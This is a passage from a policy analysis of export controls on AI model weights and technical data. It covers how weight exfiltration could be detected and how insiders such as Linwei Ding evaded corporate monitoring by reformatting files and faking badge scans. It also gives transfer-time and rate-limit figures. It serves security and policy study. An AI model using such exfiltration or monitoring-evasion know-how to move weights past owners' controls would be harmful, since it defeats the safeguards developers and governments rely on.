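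Another approach would be to require identity checks only for dangerous uses. Fable 5 already had classifiers that detected requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic could have asked for identity documents only from people who wanted help with those tasks. Far fewer users would have faced a check, and many of them would have been security professionals whose employers could vouch for them. But such an order would work only if the classifiers caught the dangerous requests, and the government complained in June that they had missed some.

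## Can anyone detect a digital transfer of weights or technical data?

Anthropic could cut off its users within ninety minutes because it ran the servers they were using, but nobody has that control over model weights that someone has copied and sent abroad. Customs officers and network operators have almost no way to recognise such a transfer. The owner has a better chance of detecting it because the owner controls the machines that hold the file, but in several known cases discovery took months or years and often began with something other than the transfer itself.

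### What a border officer has to go on

Suppose a thief takes a rack of AI chips from a warehouse and ships it to a buyer abroad. The rack is visibly missing, and the warehouse's stock no longer matches its records. The carrier has a record of the sender, the crate's weight and the delivery address. Customs officers can open the crate in transit, and an inspector can later visit the buyer and look for the chips' serial numbers.

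Copying a file leaves none of the evidence that a physical shipment does. The owner still has the original, so a stock check finds nothing missing. The companies that relay the data don't file a customs declaration. A later visit to the recipient is also of limited use, because the recipient can make more copies and keep them elsewhere.

Encryption hides the contents of a transfer. A network operator can usually see which addresses are communicating, when, and how much data they exchange, but it can't tell model weights from a hospital's backup, because well-encrypted data look like random noise. Officials can't sensibly treat encryption itself as suspicious, because most internet traffic uses it and US export rules encourage it by excluding properly encrypted data from the definition of an export.

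The remaining clue is the volume of data, which is useful inside the owner's own network but very weak anywhere else.

### How long the file takes to leave

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters times the space each one takes up. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data centre, can carry that in about 13 minutes. At 1 gigabit a second the transfer takes 2 hours 13 minutes, and at 100 megabits a second, a common speed for a home connection, it takes 22 hours.

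These times are minimums, since connections rarely run at full speed. They also depend on how the owner stores the weights. Compared with one byte per parameter, using two bytes doubles the file size and transfer time, while quantisation to half a byte halves them.

A one-terabyte file is large for one person to send but very small compared with a country's internet traffic. It holds about as much data as 140 hours of film streamed at the highest common quality. A modern undersea cable can carry more than 100 terabits a second, so the file would use less than a tenth of a second of the cable's capacity. The sender could also spread the transfer over several weeks.

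Technical data take up far less space than weights. At a generous 1 megabyte a page, 2,000 pages of design documents come to 2 gigabytes. That is a five-hundredth of the size of the weights file, and it would cross the same data-centre connection in under two seconds. A training method short enough to explain over the telephone takes up a few hundred bytes.

### How past transfers came to light

The best evidence on detection comes from older technologies. Scott, Peel and colleagues (2020), in *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers*, describe 14 cases at universities and research institutes for King's College London. Some of the cases involve physical goods, and in others the researchers did nothing unlawful. These five are the most useful here:

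| Case | What was passed on | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech, United States | Slides from a restricted course on infrared weapon aiming | The instructor noticed that they were online | 15 days |
| Yu Long, United States | Files on titanium for military jet engines | Airport officers searched his luggage | About 5 months after he took a drive to China |
| Institute for Energy Technology, Norway | Test results on nuclear fuel for Brazilian submarines | Newspapers reported it | About 20 months after the contract |
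| Hu Xiaoxiang and Hamid Reza Karimi, Norway | Alleged know-how on controlling hypersonic vehicles | Police read their published papers | About 2 years after an early paper |
| Space-science training centre, India | Courses for North Korean students | A UN panel investigated | Up to 16 years |

In none of the five did anyone spot the data as they crossed a network.

Georgia Tech's case was an accident. A retiring instructor wanted to pass a recorded course on to his successor, and the university's media staff put the files on a server that anyone could reach. In 15 days people viewed the slides 660 times, including from China, Pakistan and Iran. The university had access records and could trace most of the addresses in North America and Western Europe, but it could not do so in China or Iran, where large blocks of addresses tend to be registered to the government rather than linked to particular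 users. So even an owner who finds a leak quickly and has good logs may learn only which country the data went to.

Long was an engineer at a research centre owned by the defence contractor United Technologies. While applying for a job at a Chinese state institute, he emailed its director several documents, one of them clearly marked as export-controlled. In June 2014 he travelled to China with a company hard drive. Officers searched his bags at a New York airport that August, and when he tried to leave again three months later they found controlled documents in his checked luggage. Customs agents had found some of the evidence against John Reece Roth in a similar way. His employer's computer records showed that Long had printed the documents at work, but they were reviewed only after the search. Scott and colleagues point out that he had taken all the required training and signed all the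 forms.

Under a written contract, the Norwegian institute made a small fuel sample to the Brazilian navy's specifications, tested it in a reactor and sent back digital results. No nuclear material changed hands. The institute never applied for a licence, and a licensing system is unlikely to notice an exporter that doesn't come forward. After the press reports, the institute admitted that it had supplied controlled technology to five countries in this way.

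The other two cases are harder to interpret. Norwegian police became suspicious of Hu and Karimi because of articles they had written together on hypersonic vehicles, some of them before Hu moved to Norway. Norway expelled both men in January 2015. A court overturned the expulsions that September, and the government later won its appeal against Karimi. Much of the evidence is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether police detected a transfer or only a worrying research interest. In the other case, an official of North Korea's space agency took a satellite communications course at the Indian centre in 1999–2000. The UN later sanctioned him over a 2012 rocket launch, and in 2016 a UN panel drew attention to his training. The centre had known its students' names, but no one had asked how they might use what they learned.

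Scott and colleagues also describe two cousins who tried to smuggle a military sensor to China. Investigators caught them partly because the cousins needed to buy the sensor, so an undercover agent could take part in the deal. Someone who already has access to a file doesn't need a seller, which makes this standard investigative method much less useful against insiders.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding's case is the closest recent parallel to a theft of weights. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps the chips in its data centres run AI efficiently. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and raised the number to more than 1,000 in a later indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

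Google took reasonable care by ordinary standards. The original indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), lists its precautions. Google logged file transfers and monitored some of them for leaks. It compared where employees logged in with where they used their badges, and used both software and human analysts to look for anomalies. Only staff who needed the most sensitive files, including Ding, could open them.

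He changed the format of the material before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look as if he was at work.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and Google apparently had not looked for them. Three weeks later the company learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then searched his network history and found uploads going back 19 months. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI carried out its first search the day before.

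Google's logs therefore contained the evidence for more than a year and a half before anyone looked at it. If Ding had kept quiet about his start-up, Google might well have accepted his signed statement and closed the matter.

The files covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. They were technical data in the sense used here, and the department did not list model weights among them. The files ran to more than 2,000 pages, which is far too little data to stand out by volume.

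A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret counts stood, and in September he received a prison sentence of one year minus a day, Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports.

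Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him.

The trial showed that detecting a copy is easier than detecting an export. Google could show what Ding had taken and when, but it is much harder to show who else received it. Prosecutors did not have to answer that question because they charged him under trade-secret law, which does not require a foreign recipient. In an export-control case, they would have had to prove that he sent controlled technology abroad or released it to a foreign person.

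### Known leaks of weights

Two of the best-known leaks of model weights came from people outside the developer. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps identify a file's source.

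These leaks were easy to detect because the leakers published the files. If someone had quietly passed LLaMA to one foreign laboratory, Meta would have had very little to notice. The watermark in Mistral's copy would not have alerted Mistral either, because a watermark is useful only once the owner finds the file.

### The cases nobody has found

All of this evidence is flawed because people can only count the transfers they know about. If ten thefts are known, investigators may have caught half of 20 or 1% of 1,000, and the list of known cases would look the same.

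The list is also probably skewed towards careless people. Long carried documents through airports, Hu and Karimi published, and Ding pitched his company to investors. An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service, stays in the job and says nothing would not be discovered in any of these ways. Companies that find a theft also have reasons to keep it quiet. Scott and colleagues suggest that wilful violators are probably rare and that most researchers are willing to comply. That is plausible, but a list of detected cases can't establish it.

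Thefts come to light late, so the recent record understates them. If another theft took as long to surface as Ding's, one that began in the summer of 2025 would be surfacing only about now. Few reported thefts in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that few took place that year.

An owner can get around part of this problem by staging thefts, because it then knows the true number of attempts, which it never knows with real thieves. It gives trusted testers a dummy file as large as the real weights, asks them to get it out, and counts how often its security team notices. The owner would need many tests. Even if the team caught all of 20 staged attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The testers may also be less inventive or less patient than a foreign intelligence service.

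### Detection at the source

A transfer is by far the easiest to detect where the weights are stored, because the owner knows which machines hold the file, who may use them and what normal traffic looks like. The few legitimate reasons to copy a terabyte of weights out of a secure system include making a backup and setting up a new data centre, and the owner can require a second person to approve each copy.

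The large size of a weights file helps the defender, because a thief who gets 1% of a model's weights has nothing that works, whereas one stolen document may be valuable by itself. The owner therefore only has to detect the transfer and cut the connection before most of the file has been copied out.

The time available to detect a transfer before it finishes is the size of the file divided by the speed at which data can leave. Google questioned Ding six days after his December upload. In six days, a thief with an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection could send a 1 TB file about 650 times. If the owner had capped the outgoing rate at 63 kilobytes a second, the thief would have about 33 gigabytes, or 3% of the file. But Ding's earlier uploads took 19 months to discover, and in that time even the capped connection could have carried the whole file three times.

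A cap on speed is therefore useful only if someone is monitoring. The Bureau of Industry and Security combined a cap with monitoring in its 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. Besides the usage logs, staff vetting and yearly outside assessments already described, the rule required data centres to run insider-threat detection programmes and validated operators to keep compliance records for five years. It also told them to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as strongly as weights, which was sensible because the control-list entry covered only the weights.

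Logs are essential for reconstructing a theft, but the Google and United Technologies cases show that they don't trigger an alarm unless someone has set the system to flag specific activity. An alarm for large transfers would suit weights well, but it would not have detected Ding's transfer of documents.

Vetting is best at catching people whose loyalties are already divided when they apply. Ding began taking files three years after he joined Google, around the time a Chinese company was trying to recruit him, so a check at hiring would probably have missed him. Nationality checks also have gaps. Long had a green card, so his employer needed no deemed-export licence to show him controlled data, although Scott and colleagues imply that one was required. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a Californian company, including technology for detecting missile launches,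 was a dual citizen of the United States and China. He received 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

A yearly audit can confirm that a company has cameras, logs and access rules, and that staff follow the rules. It is far too infrequent to catch a transfer that takes 13 minutes. Its main value is that it may uncover weaknesses a thief would use, such as logs that nobody reads.

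### The six-month condition

The most unusual part of the 2025 rule was its cap on how fast data could leave. The operator had to set a separate cap for each interface, based on how much data that interface needed to send, and then monitor the flow.

BIS added a stricter requirement for interfaces whose permitted rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less. The operator could offer access only through "a narrow, well-defined API", such as one that only answers questions or fine-tunes the model, and had to review that API thoroughly and secure it against attempts to extract the model.

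Transferring a 1 TB file over six months requires a rate of only about 63 kilobytes a second (10¹² bytes over 15.8 million seconds). English text takes up roughly four bytes per token, so this is about 16,000 tokens a second. If a model writes each answer at 50 tokens a second, it reaches that rate when it serves 320 people at once. A popular chatbot would far exceed it at any hour of the day.

The six-month figure decided which interfaces needed the narrow API and the extra review. BIS can't have meant it as a limit on how fast chat services could send out data, because no large service could have stayed under it. A chat service could pass the review fairly easily, because it is supposed to send out answers and has no function for sending out the model weights.

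The total rate also overstates what one customer can do. A single stream of 50 tokens a second carries about 200 bytes a second, and at that speed 1 TB would take roughly 158 years. The total matters more if an attacker has taken control of the server itself and can hide data in the traffic to many users at once. An operator that watched only individual accounts might miss this, which is a good reason to examine the whole service. (Distillation requires much less data than copying the weights, so a limit based on file size says little about that risk.)

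The condition probably mattered most for internal connections, since a 10-gigabit link between storage servers is about 20,000 times faster than the six-month rate. Read strictly, BIS's wording would have stopped engineers from browsing and copying weights over such a link like ordinary files. They would have had to use a tool that performs only a few approved operations. This would have annoyed researchers, who often want to look inside a model, but it would also have blocked the easiest way for an insider to steal the weights.

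BIS did not specify whether to measure the original file or the smallest useful version. Quantisation to half a byte per parameter would halve the file size and lower the threshold to about 32 kilobytes a second. BIS also did not say how to treat several interfaces that are each below the threshold but together exceed it.

The condition also had a narrow reach. The rule did not require it of a laboratory that kept its weights on its own servers in California. Because BIS called off enforcement before the security deadline, nobody found out how the condition would have worked in practice.

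### How secure are the weights?

Developers and policymakers often describe the security of weights using five levels that RAND proposed in its 2024 report on the subject. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
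| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine work | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND advised developers to keep weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and restrict the interfaces through which the weights could leave. It judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from national-security agencies to reach it. The levels are useful for planning but don't measure security, because a company can't easily show that 100 skilled people would fail to get past its controls in a year.

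Anthropic has put some of this advice into practice. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had adopted a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls. It required two people to authorise access to weights, and had introduced preliminary limits on the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold them. Like BIS, it reasoned that weights are so large that a slow enough connection gives the defender time to notice a transfer. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually make it very hard to get the weights out undetected.

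This is Anthropic's description of its own security. The company designed the standard mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim to protect the weights from sophisticated insiders or from states that target the company directly. But export controls on weights are meant largely to keep them from rival states, which have the money and time to recruit an employee.

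## What have other governments and the United Nations done about intangible transfers?

A state that cannot get weights or know-how out of a laboratory in California can try one in Paris, London or Toronto, so export controls depend on other countries having similar rules. Since the 1970s, exporting countries have coordinated many of these rules through voluntary groups called export-control regimes. Members agree on common lists of controlled items, and each member writes them into its own law.

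### What the regimes ask of their members

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms and dual-use items, has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. In 2006 its members agreed on best practices under which each member's law should define what counts as an intangible export and when it takes place. The time of export is hard to determine for shared files. If an engineer in Lyon puts a drawing in a shared folder on Monday and a colleague in Brazil opens it on Friday, the export could have happened on either day. If the colleague never opens it, there may have been no export.

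Governments should also explain the rules through handbooks and seminars, and identify the companies, universities and individuals that hold controlled technology so that they can contact them directly. They should encourage the companies and universities to appoint export-control officers and run their own compliance programmes. Direct contact would suit frontier AI well, because few companies train frontier models.

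On enforcement, members support regular compliance checks, training for investigators, penalties, and surveillance of suspects where national law allows it. Exporters should keep records of what technology they transferred, between which dates and to whom, but only for licensed transfers. The Norwegian institute that sent fuel-test results to Brazil never applied for a licence, so it would have had no such record. The records help inspectors check that licence holders kept to their terms, but investigators need a suspect before they can find unlicensed exporters.

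The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) includes a separate, non-binding list of enforcement practices, some of which apply to model weights. One is to make sure that controlled data stored or sent digitally has adequate cryptographic protection. Another is to set time limits for prosecution that leave enough time to detect violations. The American limit is five years, but up to 16 years passed before a UN panel looked into North Korean students at the Indian space-training centre. The list also includes on-site checks that an export has reached its destination, which are of little use for a file that the recipient can copy.

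The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its guidelines call for members to examine transfers of design and production technology as strictly as transfers of the equipment itself. *The Role of Intangible Transfer of Technology*, by Idiart, attributes this strictness to the spread of production around the world. Governments shifted their attention from complete weapons to equipment, then to components and finally to technology, because a country that knows how to design a complex system no longer depends on its suppliers. Idiart, who advised Airbus on export compliance, adds that governments increasingly leave exporters to classify their own technology, and that the exporters take the blame if it ends up in the wrong place.

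According to Idiart, France generally requires a licence for technical data about controlled products once the technology reaches level five on a nine-level readiness scale, meaning that components or models have worked in a laboratory. Under a similar test for AI, a researcher could discuss an untried training method abroad without a licence, but would need one to discuss a method that had already improved a small experimental model. France has no such rule for training methods, and the test would be awkward to apply to AI, where trying out an idea may take an afternoon.

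No multilateral control list has an entry for model weights as of December 2026. The American entry, 4E091, was purely national, as indicated by the 9 as its third digit, which marks a control that the United States imposes on its own. The Wassenaar list has an old entry for "neural computers", but it covers hardware that physically adjusts the strength of its own connections, not trained weights. The list's other entries on computers, chips and hacking tools don't cover weights as such either.

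The Wassenaar Arrangement is unlikely to add an entry for model weights soon. Its members decide by consensus, which gives Russia a veto, and they have struggled to agree on major additions since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several members have instead introduced matching national controls on quantum computers and chip-making equipment. A group of like-minded countries could do the same for weights, but the United States, the obvious country to lead it, has just removed its own control.

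### The European Union goes by location and residence

The EU writes the regimes' lists into law that binds all its members, currently through its 2021 dual-use regulation, and national authorities issue the licences. Under the regulation, exports include sending listed software or technology outside the Union by email, telephone or other electronic means, making it available electronically to someone outside the Union, and describing it aloud over the telephone. Sending most listed items from one EU country to another needs no licence, so a laboratory in Paris can usually email a controlled file to Warsaw without authorisation but would need authorisation to email it to Boston.

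The wording on making technology available seems stricter than American practice. BIS has said that potential access is not a release. But a European company that gives a colleague in Brazil access to a controlled folder may have exported its contents before anyone opens it. Neither approach treats offering an ordinary chatbot as an export of its weights, because users can't access the weights.

The EU has no general deemed-export rule. If the engineer from the earlier examples, a citizen of country X, moves from California to a laboratory in Paris, her citizenship does not affect whether her access to listed technology counts as an export. Her new employer can normally show her the technology at work without an export licence, because neither she nor the technology leaves the EU. If she opens a file containing it while visiting country X, that is an export.

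A narrower rule covers technical assistance, which includes training, advice and passing on skills. It applies to help sent or given abroad, and to help given to a resident of a non-EU country who is visiting the Union temporarily. The rule depends on residence rather than citizenship, so a French citizen who lives in Shanghai and visits Paris for a week counts as a foreign recipient, but a Chinese citizen who lives in Lyon does not. The provider needs authorisation only if the help relates to a listed item and the authorities have warned that the item may be intended for certain uses, chiefly weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under an arms embargo. A provider who knows of such a use must report it. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt.

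The European approach is much easier on employers, who don't have to sort their staff by citizenship. But it leaves a gap that the American rule tries to close. An engineer can legally learn a method in Paris and then move abroad. She may need authorisation to explain it there, but a European court would struggle to enforce that requirement once she has left.

Weights are not on the EU's list, so a French developer can usually send them to a customer outside the Union without an EU licence. However, a "catch-all" clause requires a licence for unlisted items intended for the same dangerous uses. A member state may also control unlisted items for public security reasons, so France could restrict weights without waiting for the other 26 members.

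### China's draft of October 2026

China has gone further than the EU on AI models. On 16 October 2026 it published proposed additions to its catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), the draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Of all 40 technologies, the draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

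Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, lists the tests for large models. A model needs a licence if it meets any one of these:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The compute threshold is the one BIS chose in 2025, but the other tests also cover some models that fall below it. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so they take less compute to train. By the 6ND rule of thumb, a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. That is about an eighth of the compute threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its size.

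The ranking test also avoids the main weakness of a fixed threshold, because a model drops out of the top ten as better ones appear. But somebody has to choose the benchmarks and rank the models, a problem BIS left unsolved when it tied part of its own rule to the best open-weight model.

The government would also ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data", whatever the model's size, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is China's "AI Ban" About?* (2026). Unlike 4E091, the draft covers a good deal of know-how as well. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions design techniques for stacked AI chips, and according to Rong, the draft would require a licence for exports under its chip entries rather than ban them.

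CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Technology Export Catalogue* (2026) reproduces answers that China's commerce ministry gave reporters about how it would treat models used abroad. The test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A developer would therefore need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, though it could get one automatically where the risk is fairly low, for instance if it uses its own cloud. Access through an API, app, website or online software service would not need a licence.

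In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department treated API access to Anthropic's models as a controlled "release", according to Mayer Brown (2026).

The ministry also excluded lightweight versions of restricted models that run on users' own devices. This is hard to reconcile with its test, because a model on a phone in Jakarta has left China just as a model on a server there has. BIS took the opposite view in 2025 and kept weights under control after quantisation. China may be assuming that models small enough for a phone are too weak to matter, which would be risky if small models keep improving.

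Technology already in the public domain, through open-source release or academic papers, would be exempt. In Rong's examples, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption would not cover it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would qualify for control only by its ranking, but its weights are already public.

Releasing a model that has not yet been published would qualify for an automatic licence, according to Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026). The ministry promises to approve such filings almost at once, so the burden is small. But a Chinese developer would have to tell the government before publishing a restricted model, which no American developer had to do under 4E091. If China later wanted to stop certain releases, it would already have a procedure for refusing them.

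Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, including deals already under way. They decide for themselves whether a transfer is covered and report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Registration applies to sales of ownership, licences for use abroad, and deals that give a foreign party control of a company that owns the technology. Rong links this to Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to be bought by Meta. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the deal. Such an acquisition can transfer weights, code and a whole team without anyone sending a file.

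Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. The report is clearly meant to show that the system is easy to comply with, and two early filings are little evidence of how officials would handle a transfer they disliked.

China may not keep excluding hosted access from its controls either. The government has a good commercial reason for the exclusion, because Chinese companies earn money from API customers abroad. But by July, Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about possible limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

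### What the Security Council requires

Countries can choose not to adopt national controls, and the regimes have no power over non-members. But the UN Security Council can bind every UN member state. It did so on 28 April 2004, when it unanimously adopted resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the part that allows compulsory measures.

Resolution 1540 bars states from helping non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. It also requires every state to have effective export controls on these weapons and on "related materials". These include technology as well as goods, if they could help make or use such weapons and appear in a multilateral arrangement or on a national control list. In a 2016 resolution, the Security Council encouraged states to control intangible transfers specifically.

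A state could argue that the resolution already covers some model weights. If a government put a model on its national control list because the model could help to design a biological weapon, the weights would seem to fit the definition of "related materials". No government has tested this argument. The committee that oversees the resolution would not settle the question, because it collects reports on national laws and arranges help for states that need it, but does not investigate violations.

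The Security Council's sanctions on particular countries go further. In 2006 it banned technical assistance and training related to the nuclear and missile items that Iran and North Korea were barred from buying. It also told states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals in subjects that could help Iran's sensitive nuclear work, and in 2009 it adopted a similar measure for North Koreans. The sanctions on Iran ended in January 2016 under the nuclear deal and returned in September 2025, although Russia and China reject their return.

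At first, universities had to guess which subjects the teaching ban covered. In 2016 the council listed them for North Korea. The list includes nuclear and aerospace engineering, advanced physics, advanced materials science, and "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". A doctorate in machine learning could well fall under the last of these. Later that year, the council told states to suspend scientific cooperation with people sponsored by or representing North Korea, except for medical exchanges. Work in nuclear science, aerospace or advanced manufacturing can go ahead only if the council's sanctions committee approves it case by case. In other fields, the host government must judge that the work won't help the weapons programmes and notify the committee.

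These bans depend on nationality and sponsorship, much like the American deemed-export rule, but they forbid the teaching itself rather than requiring a licence for particular information. Officials therefore don't have to work out which part of a lecture was "required" to build a missile.

### What the North Korea panel could see

From 2009, a panel of experts, which grew to eight members, investigated violations of the North Korean sanctions for the Security Council. It had no power to search premises or compel anyone to answer questions, and could not inspect sites in North Korea. It relied on information from member states, public sources, interviews, and letters to the governments, companies and universities involved.

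These methods suited study abroad and joint research fairly well because both leave a public record. Universities and training centres keep lists of students, and scientists' papers give their names and employers. The panel could compare such records with the subjects in the resolutions and ask the host institution for an explanation. In the Indian case, it could also link a former student to his later post at North Korea's space agency.

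In its March 2022 report, the panel concluded that North Korea was still seeking material, technology and know-how abroad, including through cyber means and joint scientific research. This is reasonable evidence that the cooperation continued, but much weaker evidence that any particular project improved a missile, because a paper contains only what its authors chose to publish. The panel could not observe what a student learned in a laboratory, what colleagues later discussed by email, or what the student taught after returning home. It also could not count collaborations that produced no paper, and scientists who knew that investigators were reading the journals could stop publishing together.

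Goods gave the panel firmer evidence than conversations, which cannot be seized. When a state seized a shipment, experts could examine the parts, read serial numbers and trace them to a manufacturer. The earlier panel on Iran, which worked from 2010 until the sanctions ended, also had seized goods to inspect.

The panel's work on cybercrime shows that some digital transfers are easier to follow. In March 2024 the panel reported that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The victims notice that their money is gone, and most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, so outsiders can follow much of the stolen money between accounts. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and no public ledger records who receives the copy.

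That was among the panel's last reports. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while 13 of the Security Council's 15 members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel stopped work at the end of April, but the sanctions remain in force. In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a monitoring team outside the UN to continue the reporting. The team can use its members' intelligence, but it doesn't speak for the council, and Russia and China have no part in it.

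### Could a UN panel police model weights?

A panel would first need a rule to enforce, and the council has not explicitly banned transfers of AI models to any country. Since 2017 it has prohibited exports of machinery and electronics to North Korea under two chapters of the international customs codes. Those chapters cover servers and AI chips, but a file sent over the internet has no customs code. States must also stop any item, other than food and medicine, that they determine could directly help North Korea's armed forces develop their operational capabilities. This rule might cover model weights if "item" includes a file, but each state decides for itself.

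Suppose the council did ban such transfers, and a member state told the panel that weights from a laboratory in California were running in Pyongyang. The panel could ask the laboratory for its access logs and the cloud company for its account records. It could trace payments, interview a suspected employee and publicly name the people and companies that had helped. If the state supplied a copy of the file, independent specialists could compare it with the original. A public report might lead to sanctions on a broker or persuade other laboratories to fix the same weakness.

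At every step, the panel would depend on someone else noticing the transfer and being willing to share the evidence. Intelligence agencies may not want to reveal how they learned of it, and a company may not want to admit that it lost its most valuable file. The panel would have no sensors on networks and no right to read a laboratory's logs, so it could not observe the copy leaving. It would also work slowly. The North Korea panel normally reported to the council only twice a year. By the time a similar panel reported a transfer, the recipient could have passed the weights to others, whom the panel would have to trace one by one.

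## What happens to the control when weights are published or a model is copied through its answers?

A model's abilities can spread without the kind of transfer from one party to another that a UN panel or a customs agency looks for when it traces stolen weights. The developer can publish the weights, which takes them out of US dual-use export rules, or a rival can train its own model on the original model's answers.

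### What publication does in law

Under § 734.7 of the EAR, technology or software is published once it is available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. This includes placing a copy in a public library or posting it on an open website. A developer that lets anyone download weights needs no licence under the EAR, regardless of who downloads them. Sharing the same weights with 50 approved researchers does not count as publishing them.

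Harvard Law Review suggests that this exclusion gave Anthropic a plausible way out of the June order, because it covers widely disseminated software. That seems doubtful, since huge numbers of people could use Fable 5 but none of them could download it.

BIS may also be able to narrow the exclusion. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* describes how far the agency has used its legal authority, which may go further. BIS has already made exceptions. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code in electronic form is subject to them unless its publisher meets separate conditions. Since 2020, BIS has also controlled the online posting of certain files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Weights resemble these files fairly closely, because a computer runs them and people learn little from reading them.

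BIS could therefore try to write a similar exception for weights. In 2025 it explicitly exempted published weights instead, because it judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the risks. Just Security points out that controlling published weights would also require developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access.

### After the release

Deleting a model's download page doesn't remove the copies already on other people's computers. Open licences usually let those people change the model and publish the result. On 13 June, the day after Commerce's order to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under an open licence and advertised "borderless access", according to Lawfare. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, but the order gave customers a reason to try it. On 14 June, Rio de Janeiro's city government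 published a model built on Alibaba's open Qwen, which the city would still have if Alibaba withdrew Qwen.

Anthropic could add a new classifier to Fable 5 in June because every request went through its servers. The developer of an open model cannot do this. Critics of open release fear that built-in safeguards, in Just Security's words, "evaporate once the weights are public" because anyone can retrain the model.

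Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the same gap applied to Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, a model with its hacking skills would appear between October 2026 and January 2027, and anyone could download it. The lag may be longer in other fields.

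China's government could slow these releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance them. The filing requirement in Beijing's October draft would at least give officials advance notice of releases.

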